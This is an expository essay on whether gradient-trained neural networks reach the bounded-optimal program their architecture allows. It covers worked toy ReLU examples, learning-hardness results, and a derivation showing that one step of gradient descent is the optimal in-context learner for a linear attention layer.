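# Bounded optimality in neural networks: whether gradient training finds the best program an architecture can run

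## What bounded optimality means and how networks are trained

An artificial agent meets the standard of bounded optimality when it runs the best program its machine can run for the environment it acts in. The idea took shape in artificial intelligence research in the 1980s and 1990s as an alternative to perfect rationality, an older standard that requires the best possible action at every moment, regardless of how long that action takes to work out.

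The idea carries over fairly naturally to neural networks. Engineers fix a network's structure, and training then sets its weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. The structure corresponds to the machine, and a setting of the weights corresponds to the program. So for any trained network, one can ask whether training found the best program that the structure can run.

### Four kinds of rationality

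*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a 1995 paper by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, gave the idea a formal version and compared four things that "rational" might mean for a machine. It defines a perfectly rational agent as one that acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). Such an agent need not be omniscient, since the probabilities can be its own, but it must choose instantly. Choosing takes computation, which takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments.

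Most AI research up to then had studied a weaker property, calculative rationality. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the action that would have been right when it began deliberating. A chess program of this kind picks the correct move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

One fix is to let the agent decide what to compute. For each decision, a metalevel rational agent finds the best combination of a computation and the action it selects. But deciding what to compute is itself a computation, and often a harder one than the original problem.

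Bounded optimality ranks whole programs, whereas the other standards rank actions or stretches of deliberation. Russell and Subramanian choose programs because designers control them, and actions and computations follow from them. Because bounded optimality ranks only programs the machine can run, it also can't require something that no program could do.

Three earlier writers had come close to this idea. The economist Herbert Simon held that limits on computing should count as constraints on a choice, just as facts about the outside world do. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1953), Simon observed that a chess player needs only a good move, not the best one. He tried this on two chess combinations, each about eight moves long, and a complete analysis of each took only about 100 lines of play. The general strategy, which Simon named satisficing, is to go through the options until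 one meets a preset threshold (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bounded Rationality*). Russell and Subramanian objected that this work could sometimes find the best threshold but never varied the agent's design.

The statistician I. J. Good pointed out in 1952 that rules of rational behaviour take time and effort to apply. He later used the term "type II rationality" for maximising expected utility after accounting for that time and effort. Russell and Subramanian read this as metalevel rationality, though they say Good may have meant something broader.

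Eric Horvitz, a researcher in medical computing, was using the term "bounded optimality" by 1987. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz 2013, the online version of a 1989 paper) applies it to a system that selects whichever of its available reasoning strategies has the greatest value, after accounting for the time and other resources the reasoning uses. In the paper's example, a computer in an intensive-care unit must estimate the probability of a condition before it starts a costly treatment. One method gives a rough answer early, and another starts slowly but becomes more precise. The patient's symptoms are already changing fast, so an answer loses value with delay, but the more precise method is better as long as the value falls slowly enough. If the patient suddenly shows critical signs of poor oxygenation, the value falls much faster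 and the rough method becomes better. Horvitz's system chooses a strategy for each problem, whereas Russell and Subramanian look for a single program that does best over everything the agent is likely to meet.

### The definitions

An agent receives percepts (observations) and produces actions. Its *agent function* f assigns an action to every possible history of percepts. This may be a null action if the agent is still computing. The agent function describes only the agent's behaviour, not how the agent produces it.

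The *architecture* M is the machine. Russell and Subramanian treat it as a fixed interpreter. At each time step M takes a program l, the agent's internal state and the current percept, runs the program for that one step, and returns a new internal state and an action. With each architecture comes a finite language L_M, which is simply the set of all programs that M can run. A program l running on M produces exactly one agent function, written Agent(l, M). The reverse doesn't hold, because many agent functions have no program on M that produces them. The ones that do have a program make up the feasible set:

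Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some l in L_M }

Feasibility is a much stricter condition than computability. A function is computable if some program eventually returns the right output. It is feasible on M only if a program on M returns that output at the right time.

Next comes a score. A utility function U assigns a number to the whole history of states that the environment E passes through. The designer supplies U, and the agent need not contain any representation of it. The value of a program is the utility of the history that results when the program runs on M in E:

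V(l, M, E) = U(effects(Agent(l, M), E))

where effects(f, E) is the history that the agent function f brings about in E. If the designer is unsure which environment the agent will face, V becomes an average over a set **E** of environments, each weighted by its probability.

Perfect rationality and bounded optimality can now stand side by side. ("Argmax" means whichever item makes the expression largest.)

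f_opt = argmax of V(f, **E**) over all agent functions f

l_opt = argmax of V(l, M, **E**) over all programs l in L_M

The only real difference is that the perfect agent function is the best of all functions, regardless of the machine, while the bounded-optimal program is the best of the programs this particular machine can run.

Suppose, as Russell and Subramanian do, that the environment consists of tournament chess games against human grandmasters and that M is an ordinary personal computer. Then f_opt is the agent function that always makes the move with the most expected points. No program on the computer produces it. A short program could search the game tree to the end and find the theoretically best move, but in a tournament game it would run out of time while still searching. The agent function it actually produces is one that never moves and loses on time. So f_opt lies outside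 Feasible(M), even though the program for computing the best move is easy to write.

If the computer has eight megabytes (2²⁶ bits) of program memory, it can hold any of 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs, a number with about twenty million digits. Most of them don't play legal chess. Among those that do, at least one has the best expected result under tournament conditions, and any program that achieves this result is bounded-optimal. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell likewise argues that a machine with finite speed and memory can run only finitely many programs, so one of them, or a small class of equivalent ones, does better than all the rest.

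Nobody knows what the best chess program for that computer is, and Russell and Subramanian moved on to machines simple enough to solve. In one small example an agent has three decision procedures. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and yield answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline arrives at a random moment within ten seconds, every moment being equally likely, and the agent then acts on the best answer it has finished. Running only the 7-second procedure gives the best answer but finishes in time just 30% of the time, for an expected value of 0.21. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one gives 0.25, and that is the best any sequence can do. (The 5-second procedure alone also gives 0.25, so a bounded-optimal program need not be unique.)

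Russell and Subramanian also simulated a machine that sorts letters by reading zip codes. Its procedures were forty neural networks with different running times. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks beat the best single network by about 7% on the same hardware. They assumed a formula for each network's accuracy and optimised the choice and order of the networks, but not the weights inside them. For a single neural network, the whole problem is finding the best weights. A theorem in the same paper does concern learning near-optimal programs.

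### Networks and their training

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers in it. It consists of layers, and each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more adjustable number (a bias, which usually counts among the weights) and passes the total through a fixed *activation function*. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero:

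ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A whole layer with input list x, weight table W and biases b outputs ReLU(Wx + b), which becomes the next layer's input. A network's depth is its number of layers, and a layer's width is its number of units. Without a nonlinear activation function, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer can.

The *architecture* of a network is everything that stays fixed: the layers and their widths, the activation functions, the connections, and the precision with which the computer stores numbers. A *program* is one setting of the weights, together with the function it computes. A tiny case makes this concrete. Take a network with one input, two ReLU units, no biases and a weighted sum at the end:

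f(x) = a·ReLU(u·x) + c·ReLU(v·x)

With u = 1, v = −1, a = 1 and c = 1, the network computes the absolute value of x. If c is −1 instead, it returns x unchanged. These are two different programs that the same architecture can run.

To set the weights, people usually choose a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and run an algorithm that adjusts the weights to reduce it. For predicting quantities, the usual loss is the squared difference between the output and the right answer. For choosing among categories, or predicting the next word of a text, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the right answer. This loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A lower loss corresponds to a higher value V.

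*Gradient descent* is the algorithm. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one per weight, and each slope tells how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly and the others stayed put. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its slope and then repeats. If w stands for all the weights and L for the loss, one step is

w ← w − η∇L(w)

where ∇L(w) is the gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. An algorithm known as backpropagation computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the layers. This keeps the method affordable even with billions of weights.

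Computing the gradient over a whole dataset for every step would still be slow. *Stochastic gradient descent* estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, takes a step, and draws another batch. Each step is noisy but takes little computation, so the method can take many of them. Most networks in use today are trained with some refinement of this procedure.

The weights start at random values. If two units in a layer began with identical incoming and outgoing weights, they would receive identical gradients at every step and remain identical throughout training. *Random initialisation* prevents this. It also means that two training runs with the same data and architecture can end at different programs.

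Large language models use the transformer architecture, which relies on an operation called *attention*. The model first turns a text into a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a list of numbers. From each list, attention computes three more lists, called the query, key and value. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens available to it, converts the scores into positive proportions that add up to one, and averages those tokens' values in those proportions. The proportions depend on the text, so information can travel between distant words when their queries and keys match. A transformer alternates attention with ordinary layers like those above, and adds the output of each stage to its input. Gradient descent sets the tables of weights that produce queries, keys and values, along with all the other weights.

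### A best program and a search for it

The two-unit network is small enough to show how training can go wrong. The task is again to compute the absolute value, but with only two inputs, 1 and −1, which are equally likely. The correct output is 1 for both, and the weights given earlier achieve a squared loss of zero.

If gradient descent starts with all four weights at 0.5, the network returns 0.5 for the input 1, which is too low. For the input −1, both units receive a negative number and output zero. A slight change to any weight leaves them at zero, so this input contributes nothing to the gradient. The input 1 pushes all four weights up to about 0.71, where the network correctly returns 1 for that input but still returns 0 for −1. The average loss is then 0.5, but the gradient is zero, so training stops. The outcome is the same with unequal starting weights of 0.5 for u and 0.3 for v.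 If v instead starts at −0.5 and the other three weights at 0.5, each unit handles one input and the loss goes to zero.

So the same architecture, data and algorithm can reach the best program or miss it, depending on the starting point. It is unclear how much this matters for real networks. In the toy network, two random input weights have the same sign half the time. With ten units, the chance that all ten weights have the same sign is 1 in 512, so extra width makes this trap rare. Larger networks may have other traps, or few that matter.

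A more general reason for doubt comes from an objection to treating minds as optimal within their limits, which the philosopher Thomas Icard (2023) discusses in *Resource Rationality* and takes from work by van Rooij and colleagues. The objection is that identifying the best strategy under limited resources is often as hard as the task the strategy is for. Later work extends the point to evolution, which would also have to find the optimum. Icard answers that the standard is external. It assesses how well an agent does with what it has, and doesn't require the agent to work out the optimum or aim at it. That seems right as a defence of the standard, and it applies equally to networks, because whether a setting of the weights is the best doesn't depend on how it was found. But it doesn't make the best setting any easier to find. Hardness results, however, usually concern the worst case over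 a whole class of problems, and finding the best setting for a given network on a given task may be much easier.

The definition implies that a finite machine has a best program, but it doesn't settle whether a search that starts at random and takes small downhill steps will find that program.

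## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

To ask this of a particular network, one first has to decide what stands for each term in Russell and Subramanian's definition. The architecture, including the number of bits that store each weight, takes the place of the machine M, and the language L_M is the set of all settings w of the weights. (A network with P weights of b bits each has 2 to the power Pb of them.) The environment is a probability distribution D over pairs (x, y), an input and its right answer. Utility is minus the loss, so

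V(w, M, D) = −L(w), with L(w) = E[ℓ(f_w(x), y)]

where f_w is the function that the network computes with weights w, ℓ is the loss on one example, and E is the average over D. L(w) is the *population loss*, an average over everything the distribution can produce and not just over the examples in a training set. The bounded-optimal program is the w with the lowest L(w).

Time mostly stops mattering for an ordinary network, because it does the same arithmetic for every input. No setting of the weights can lose on time as the chess program did. If the network labels independently drawn examples, its actions also don't affect later inputs. Russell and Subramanian call an environment episodic if it resets to a randomly drawn state after each decision, as it does for this network and for their mail sorter.

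The precision of the weights matters because it can determine whether a best program exists. Proofs usually treat weights as real numbers, in which case there may be no best program. If a network can separate two categories perfectly, multiplying its last layer of weights by ten makes its probabilities more extreme and lowers the logarithmic loss, and this can be repeated without limit. At finite precision, the weights have only finitely many settings, so at least one setting must have the lowest loss.

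### Four losses and two gaps

The loss of a trained network means little until there is something to compare it with. Four losses matter here:

- L_Bayes is the loss of the Bayes-optimal predictor, the best function of any kind, with no limit on computation. It is above zero whenever the input leaves the answer uncertain.
- L_BO is the loss of the bounded-optimal program.
- L_reach is the lowest loss in the *reachable set*, which holds the programs that a stated training procedure returns with non-negligible probability from its random starting points. "Non-negligible" needs a number, say one run in a hundred.
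- L_run is the loss of the network in hand.

Each loss is at least as large as the one before, unless an unusual run landed outside the reachable set. The *architecture gap* is L_BO − L_Bayes, and training cannot reduce it. The *training gap* is L_run − L_BO. Part of it, L_run − L_reach, may be bad luck that someone could recover from by running the same procedure again from other starting points. The rest, L_reach − L_BO, remains until someone changes the procedure.

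The claim that a network is the best its architecture allows means that its training gap is zero, or below some stated tolerance. Finding one sufficiently better setting of the weights refutes the claim. Confirming it is harder because that requires an argument about every setting.

### One unit, worked out

The smallest useful example is a network with a single weight w that computes max(0, wx). The correct output is max(0, x), the input x follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and the loss is half the mean squared error.

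If w is positive, the network errs only on positive inputs, where its output is off by (w − 1)x. The average of x² is 1, and positive inputs contribute half of that, so L(w) = (w − 1)²/4. If w is negative, the network returns zero for positive inputs, where it should return x, and wx for negative inputs, where it should return zero. Adding the losses from both halves of the inputs gives L(w) = (1 + w²)/4.

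*Gradient flow*, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, changes w at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss. From a positive start, the rate is (1 − w)/2, and w goes to 1, where the loss is 0. From a negative start, the rate is −w/2, so w shrinks towards zero as e^(−t/2) and the loss approaches 1/4. Zero is not a local minimum, because the loss falls steeply just to the right of it, but a flow that starts on the left never reaches that side.

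A final loss of 1/4 can also be the lowest the network can achieve. Suppose the same network has to learn the absolute value of x. One unit can match only one side of that function, so its lowest possible loss is 1/4, at w = 1 or w = −1. Gradient flow reaches one of these weights from any start except zero.

| Task and starting weight | L_Bayes | L_BO | L_reach | L_run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x), positive start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
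| max(0, x), negative start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| absolute value, any start but zero | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The table assumes that the procedure draws positive and negative starts equally often, which is why L_reach is 0 in the second row. If it drew only negative starts, L_reach would be 1/4 too, and restarting would not help.

The result with more units depends on how they combine. When the network adds the outputs of m units and all the weights start below zero, the gradient on negative inputs pushes every weight up at the same speed, in proportion to the summed output. The weight closest to zero therefore reaches zero while the sum is still positive, and keeps rising. So gradient flow always succeeds with two or more units and unequal starting weights.

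Now give each unit an output weight a_i as well, as ordinary networks do, so that the network computes the sum of a_i·max(0, w_i·x). Let the output weights start at zero and the input weights at small random values, positive or negative with equal probability. The network at first returns zero everywhere, which is already correct for negative inputs, so no gradient ever moves a unit with a negative w_i. The other units grow until their products a_i·w_i add up to 1. This works if at least one input weight starts out positive, which has probability 1 − 2^(−m). With ten units the procedure fails about once in a thousand runs. (The output weights needn't start at exactly zero. Gradient flow keeps w_i² − a_i² constant, so an input weight that starts out larger in size than its output weight can't change sign.)

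The units that learn can then be merged into one. For a positive w_i, the term a_i·max(0, w_i·x) equals a_i·w_i·max(0, x), and the sum of all such terms is max(0, x). The one-unit network could always run this program, but training failed to find it half the time. Practitioners also widen larger networks for training.

With several inputs the merging is less automatic, because units can point in different directions. Chistikov, Englert and Lazić (2023), in *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network*, proved a version of it for networks of any width with one hidden layer (one layer of units between input and output). If a single unit generated the right answers and the training inputs correlate with that unit, gradient flow from a small start reaches zero loss. It also tends towards solutions whose weights have the lowest possible rank, which roughly means that they vary along as few directions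 as possible. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) explains that at the start, while the weights are tiny, the network's output is close to zero, so each unit moves almost independently of the others and many units turn towards the same few directions. For networks with more than one hidden layer, the question seems to be wide open.

A single unit with one input is also an unusually hard case, because its weight can only get from −1 to 1 by passing through zero. With more inputs, the weights can go around zero instead. *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) proves that gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent and gradient flow all learn a single unit from a random start with at least some constant probability. *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) finds that adding a bias makes the problem significantly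 harder, and describes cases in which gradient descent fails.

Step size also affects which program training finds. Stochastic gradient descent with one example per step and learning rate η moves a negative weight from w to w(1 − ηx²) whenever x is negative. If x² is larger than 1/η, the weight jumps over zero and the unit goes on to learn the target. With η = 0.1, this requires an x below −3.16, which occurs about once in 1,300 steps. So a cruder, noisier method may find a program that gradient flow can't reach.

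### What a finite training set adds

The example used the population loss, but a real training procedure has only a sample. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the excess loss of a learned function into three parts. *Approximation error* is the extra population loss of the best function in the chosen family, compared with the best function of any kind. It equals the architecture gap if the family is everything the architecture can run. *Estimation error* is the extra population loss of the function that fits the sample best, compared with the best in the family. *Optimisation error* is the change in population loss when the algorithm stops short of that best fit. The training gap is the sum of estimation and optimisation error, except that Bottou and Bousquet average over random training sets, while the gap here is for a single run.

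Optimisation error can be negative, because a function that fits the training sample less closely sometimes has a lower loss on the whole distribution. This is one reason to measure the training gap in population loss. A network can have almost the lowest possible training loss and still be far from bounded-optimal, or the other way round.

If we add random noise with standard deviation 1 to the right answers in the one-unit example, L_Bayes and L_BO both rise to 1/2. The best fit to 100 examples typically misses w = 1 by about 0.14, which gives an estimation error of about 0.005. A network stuck at w = 0 has a training gap of 0.25, fifty times the estimation error. More data would shrink the estimation error but wouldn't by itself move the stuck network away from w = 0.

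Bottou and Bousquet's results on running time assume that the function is linear in its weights and that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), with a single minimum. Under those assumptions, training for long enough makes the optimisation error as small as desired, but this is not guaranteed for neural networks.

### A guarantee and its condition

Russell and Subramanian did prove a guarantee for learned programs, their Theorem 7. It concerns the machine from the previous section that runs several decision procedures in sequence and acts on the best finished answer. A learning algorithm outside the agent supplies one procedure for each possible running time. With probability at least 1 − δ, a learned procedure is worth at most ε less than the best one with the same running time. The algorithm also estimates what each procedure is worth, and with probability at least 1 − δ_q the estimate is off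 by at most ε_q. The designer then builds the sequence l that looks best according to the estimates. The theorem is that

V(l_opt, M, **E**) − V(l, M, **E**) ≤ ε + 2ε_q

with probability greater than 1 − m(δ + δ_q), where m is now the number of procedures in the best sequence.

The proof starts from the best sequence and replaces each procedure with the learned one that takes the same time. The value of a sequence is a weighted average of the values of its procedures, so this lowers the value by at most ε. The designer may choose a different sequence, but its estimated value must be at least as high. The estimates can be up to ε_q too high for the chosen sequence and up to ε_q too low for the other, so the choice can lose up to another 2ε_q. In the earlier example with a random deadline, the best sequence had two procedures and was worth 0.25. With ε = 0.01, ε_q = 0.005 and both failure probabilities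 at 1%, the learned sequence is worth at least 0.23 with probability above 96%.

A single network has no sequence to arrange, so all that remains of the theorem is ε, the gap between the learned network and the best one. The theorem assumes this gap can be achieved, by requiring that the language of procedures be *agnostically learnable*. This means that the learner can, with high probability, come within ε of the best rule in the language, without assuming that the right answers follow any rule in it.

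Russell and Subramanian cite results that for some languages the necessary number of examples grows only polynomially. The number of examples is rarely the obstacle for a network either, at least in theory. A network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each can represent 2^16,000 programs. By a standard bound, about 2.2 million examples are enough to ensure, with 99% probability, that the program with the lowest error on those examples has a true error rate within ten percentage points of the best program's. But finding that program by trying them all is infeasible, so for networks the condition depends on computing time.

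### Why networks don't generally meet it

Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*, studied the task of choosing weights to minimise squared error on a given set of examples. For a single ReLU with many inputs, the task is easy if a perfect fit exists, because it becomes a linear program, which can be solved quickly. If no perfect fit exists, the task is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems, and nobody has found one. Even getting within a large factor of the lowest error is NP-hard. With two or more ReLUs, the task is NP-hard even when a perfect fit exists, so a zero-loss program can exist and still be hard to find.

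These results concern *proper* learning, in which the learner's answer must be a program of the given architecture, as bounded optimality also requires. A similar result holds for *halfspaces*, rules that output yes on one side of a flat boundary and no on the other. A halfspace is equivalent to a single unit with a yes-or-no output. *Weighted Polynomial Approximations* (2014) credits Feldman and colleagues, and Guruswami and Raghavendra, with proofs that proper agnostic learning of halfspaces is NP-hard even if the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing.

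Such proofs do not always depend on contrived inputs. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren, 2023) proves hardness for inputs drawn from the standard normal distribution, with only the labels left arbitrary. With n input variables, about n/ε² examples are enough to come within ε of the best halfspace's error, but the fastest known algorithm takes about n^(1/ε²) steps. If n is 100 and ε is 0.1, that is 10,000 examples and 10^200 steps, ignoring constant factors.

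Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that no algorithm can do much better, assuming that Learning With Errors, a problem from cryptography, is hard. The problem is to tell slightly wrong linear equations about a secret list of numbers from pure noise. They hide a secret direction in the data and cut space into thin stripes across it, with labels that alternate from stripe to stripe. The best halfspace predicts these labels only slightly better than chance, but no halfspace beats chance when the labels are pure noise. An algorithm that reliably came close to the best halfspace would therefore distinguish the two cases and solve the cryptographic problem. A similar argument covers the single ReLU. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extends the result to halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin,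 so leaving out the bias doesn't remove the difficulty.

Some of the assumptions behind this field have recently been challenged. Goel and colleagues also gave sharper running-time estimates for two or more ReLUs, based on a variant of the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts, so the variant is false too. The NP-hardness results don't depend on the hypothesis. Anthropic found a quantum attack on some versions of Learning With Errors that have extra algebraic structure. But it found no better attack on the mainstream unstructured systems, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The halfspace results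 use the unstructured version.

These results don't make a training gap inevitable, because the proofs allow any labels, including ones built to hide a secret. When inputs are normally distributed, fast algorithms can also meet a looser target by finding a halfspace whose error rate is at most a fixed multiple of the best halfspace's, plus ε. But Theorem 7 can't simply be carried over to networks, and a claim that a given network is bounded-optimal needs evidence about that network and its task.

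### Choices that change the verdict

Whether a trained network passes the test can depend on details that people often leave unstated, such as what counts as a machine of the same size. Two units without output weights, max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x), have two parameters and can compute the absolute value of x exactly. One unit with an output weight, a·max(0, wx), also has two parameters but can't get below a loss of 1/4 on the same task. So "the best network with this many parameters" is usually a stricter standard than "the best program for this architecture". Parameters can also be redundant. Doubling a and halving w leaves the function unchanged, and Goel and colleagues use this freedom to fix every output weight at 1 or −1 without losing any function.

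Numerical precision can determine whether a loss counts as a training gap or an architecture gap. Suppose the target is max(0, 0.3x) and training ends at w = 0.25, with a loss of 0.000625. If the machine stores weights finely enough to hold 0.3, that loss is a training gap. If it stores them only in steps of 0.25, the network is bounded-optimal and the same loss is an architecture gap. Precision can also affect the search. In the stochastic example, a negative weight keeps shrinking toward zero until an extreme input arrives. Within about two thousand steps, single-precision arithmetic rounds the weight to exactly zero. Standard software sets the slope of a ReLU to zero there, so training can no longer change the unit.

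Loss and accuracy can also rank programs differently. Suppose one program gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 on all of ten yes-or-no questions, and another gives it 0.99 on nine of them and 0.4 on the tenth. The first program gets every question right but has an average logarithmic loss of 0.67, while the second gets one wrong and has a loss of only 0.10. Huang and Juba cite a proof that minimising a convex stand-in for the error rate can give a halfspace whose error rate is many times the best possible for halfspaces, even with normally distributed inputs. A network that is optimal for the loss it trained on may therefore be far from optimal in accuracy, which is often what its users care about.

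The training gap also depends on the data distribution. If only 1% of the inputs in the one-unit example were positive, and their sizes followed the same bell curve, the program stuck at w = 0 would have a training gap of 0.005 instead of 0.25. It would look nearly optimal until someone used it on mostly positive inputs. The distribution also affects how hard the search is. With normally distributed inputs, the fastest known algorithm for halfspaces takes polynomial time for any fixed ε, but with arbitrary inputs even doing better than guessing is hard.

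Finally, the reachable set depends on the training budget. With the stochastic method and a learning rate of 0.1, about 92% of the runs that start below zero are still there after 100 steps, but only about 46% are after 1,000. Bottou and Bousquet distinguish learning limited by the number of examples from learning limited by computing time. When time is the limit, a rough method that processes more data can beat an exact one. They find that stochastic gradient descent gives some of the best results on new data, even though it is poor at minimising the loss on a fixed sample. Anyone judging a training procedure should therefore report how many examples and how much computation it was allowed.

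## Deriving the best program by proof

For a few small architectures, researchers have derived the bounded-optimal program mathematically and know its exact loss. The most complete case is a single layer of simplified attention that must infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Its best program is one step of gradient descent. Gradient flow reaches this program from suitable starting points, although the program's loss is well above the Bayes-optimal predictor's.

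### The task and the layer

In-context learning means solving a new task from examples in the input, with the weights unchanged. Here each input, or prompt, contains n worked examples and a query. Behind every prompt is a fresh hidden list β of d coefficients. An example is a pair (x_i, y_i), where x_i is a list of d numbers and

y_i = β·x_i + noise

The product β·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. The network has to predict the answer for the query x_q. All entries of β and of the x's are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and the noise has variance σ². For example, if d is 1, there is no noise, and the prompt shows the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), then β must be 3 and the answer for x_q = 4 is 12.

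The Bayes-optimal predictor for this task estimates β by *ridge regression*, a version of least squares that pulls the estimate towards zero when the data are noisy, and multiplies the estimate by x_q. If there is no noise and there are at least as many examples as coefficients, it recovers β exactly and its loss is zero.

Ordinary attention converts its scores into positive proportions with an operation called softmax. Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the raw scores. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, analysed one layer of this kind. Each example is one token v_i, which is x_i with y_i attached at the end. The query token v_q has a zero where the answer would be. The layer multiplies each example's value by its score against the query and adds up the results, and a final list of weights h turns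 the sum into a single number:

ŷ = hᵀ W_V G W_Kᵀ W_Q v_q, with G = Σ v_i v_iᵀ

W_V, W_K and W_Q are the tables of weights for values, keys and queries. G is a table of sums over the examples: each entry of x times each other entry, each entry of x times y, and y squared. The weights enter the formula only through the products u = W_Vᵀh and M = W_KᵀW_Q, so it shortens to ŷ = uᵀGMv_q. With d = 5 the layer has 114 weights, but its output depends on them only through the 6 numbers in u and 30 of the numbers in M.

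For each prompt, this prediction has the form a·x_q, where the list a depends on the examples and the weights but not on the query. So the layer in effect computes an estimate a of the hidden β and applies it to the query.

### The loss as a distance

Write β̂ for the ridge estimate. The error of the layer's prediction is the error of the ridge prediction plus the difference between the two predictions. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, but its average is zero, because the ridge prediction is already the best one given the prompt and its remaining error is uncorrelated with anything computed from the prompt. The query's entries are independent with variance 1, so the average squared difference between the predictions is just the squared distance between a and β̂. Therefore

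L = L_Bayes + E‖a − β̂‖²

The smallest value the distance term can take is the architecture gap.

The layer can't bring this term to zero, because it can't divide. Each entry of a is a weighted sum of entries of G, and these are all sums of products of two numbers from the prompt. The ridge estimate is

β̂ = (S + σ²I)⁻¹ c, with S = Σ x_i x_iᵀ and c = Σ y_i x_i

where I is the identity table, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula calls for inverting a table that is different for every prompt. With d = 1 and no noise, this is simply division by the sum of the x_i². For the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), c is 15 and S is 5, so β̂ is 3. For the pairs (0.5, 1.5) and (1, 3), c is 3.75 and S is 1.25, and β̂ is again 3. The layer can compute c, but it has to multiply it by the same constant in both prompts. The best constant for two examples is 1/4, which gives estimates of 3.75 and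 0.94.

### Why the best constant multiple wins

Mahankali and colleagues use two symmetries to show that a multiple of c is the best the layer can do. This needs proof because G contains other sums that might help.

Flipping the signs of β and all the noise in a prompt gives a new prompt that is exactly as likely as the old one. This changes the sign of every y_i, β̂ and c, but not the parts of G that contain only x's or y squared. When any of these unchanged parts multiplies β̂ or c, the products from the two prompts cancel, so the average is zero. Only the part of G that contains x times y remains, which is c.

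The other symmetry is rotation. Rotating all the x's and β together also leaves the probabilities unchanged. It follows that c has no preferred direction. The average products of the entries of c with those of β̂ form a multiple of the identity table, and so do the average products of the entries of c with each other. One constant η therefore makes the leftover β̂ − ηc uncorrelated with everything the layer can compute:

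η = E[β̂·c] / E[c·c]

The distance then splits as in Pythagoras's theorem:

E‖a − β̂‖² = E‖a − ηc‖² + E‖ηc − β̂‖²

The weights have no effect on the last term, which is the architecture gap. The term before it is zero when a = ηc, which the layer can achieve, so a = ηc is the global optimum.

The formula is also one step of gradient descent. One way to fit the examples is to minimise half the sum of (b·x_i − y_i)² over b, starting from b = 0. The gradient there is −c, so a step with learning rate η gives b = ηc. The outer training adjusts the layer's weights, and the resulting program carries out one training step of its own on each prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues had already constructed weights by hand that carry out this step, and found in experiments that trained layers behave the same way. Mahankali and colleagues proved that no other weights do better.

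### Putting in numbers

Without noise, c equals Sβ, and the loss of a program that predicts with ηc is

L = E‖β − ηSβ‖² = d − 2ηnd + η²nd(n + d + 1)

This uses two averages. S averages n times the identity. S² averages n(n + d + 1) times the identity, because each example paired with itself contributes d + 2 and each of the n(n − 1) pairs of different examples contributes 1. Setting the slope in η to zero gives

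η = 1/(n + d + 1) and L_BO = d(d + 1)/(n + d + 1)

For d = 5 and n = 20, the step size is 1/26 and the loss is 30/26, or about 1.15. A program that always answers zero has a loss of 5. A step of 1/n would give the right estimate on average, but its loss would be 1.5, so the smaller step is better even though its estimate is a little too small on average.

Mahankali and colleagues assume some noise. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) treats the noise-free case and obtains the same step size. With noise, the same calculation gives η = 1/(n + d + 1 + σ²), so noise of variance 1 has the same effect on the step size as one more coefficient to estimate.

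The architecture gap depends on the length of the prompt. These are the noise-free values for d = 5:

| Examples n | L_Bayes | L_BO | Architecture gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.73 | 2.73 |
| 20 | 0 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Two examples reveal little about five coefficients, so the layer does nearly as well as possible. With five examples, exact inversion of S recovers all five coefficients, and the layer falls furthest short of the best possible performance because it can't invert S. With a hundred, S is close to 100 times the identity in every prompt, so a fixed constant works almost as well as the inverse.

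The optimum also changes with the distribution of the inputs. If the x's vary more in some directions than in others, the best program takes a *preconditioned* step, which means that each direction gets its own step size. Ahn and colleagues give the sizes. In a direction with variance λ, the step applied to the average c/n is

1 / ( λ(n + 1)/n + (sum of all the variances)/n )

For two inputs with variances 4 and 1 and n = 20 examples, the step sizes are about 0.22 and 0.77. As n grows, they approach 0.25 and 1, the inverses of the variances.

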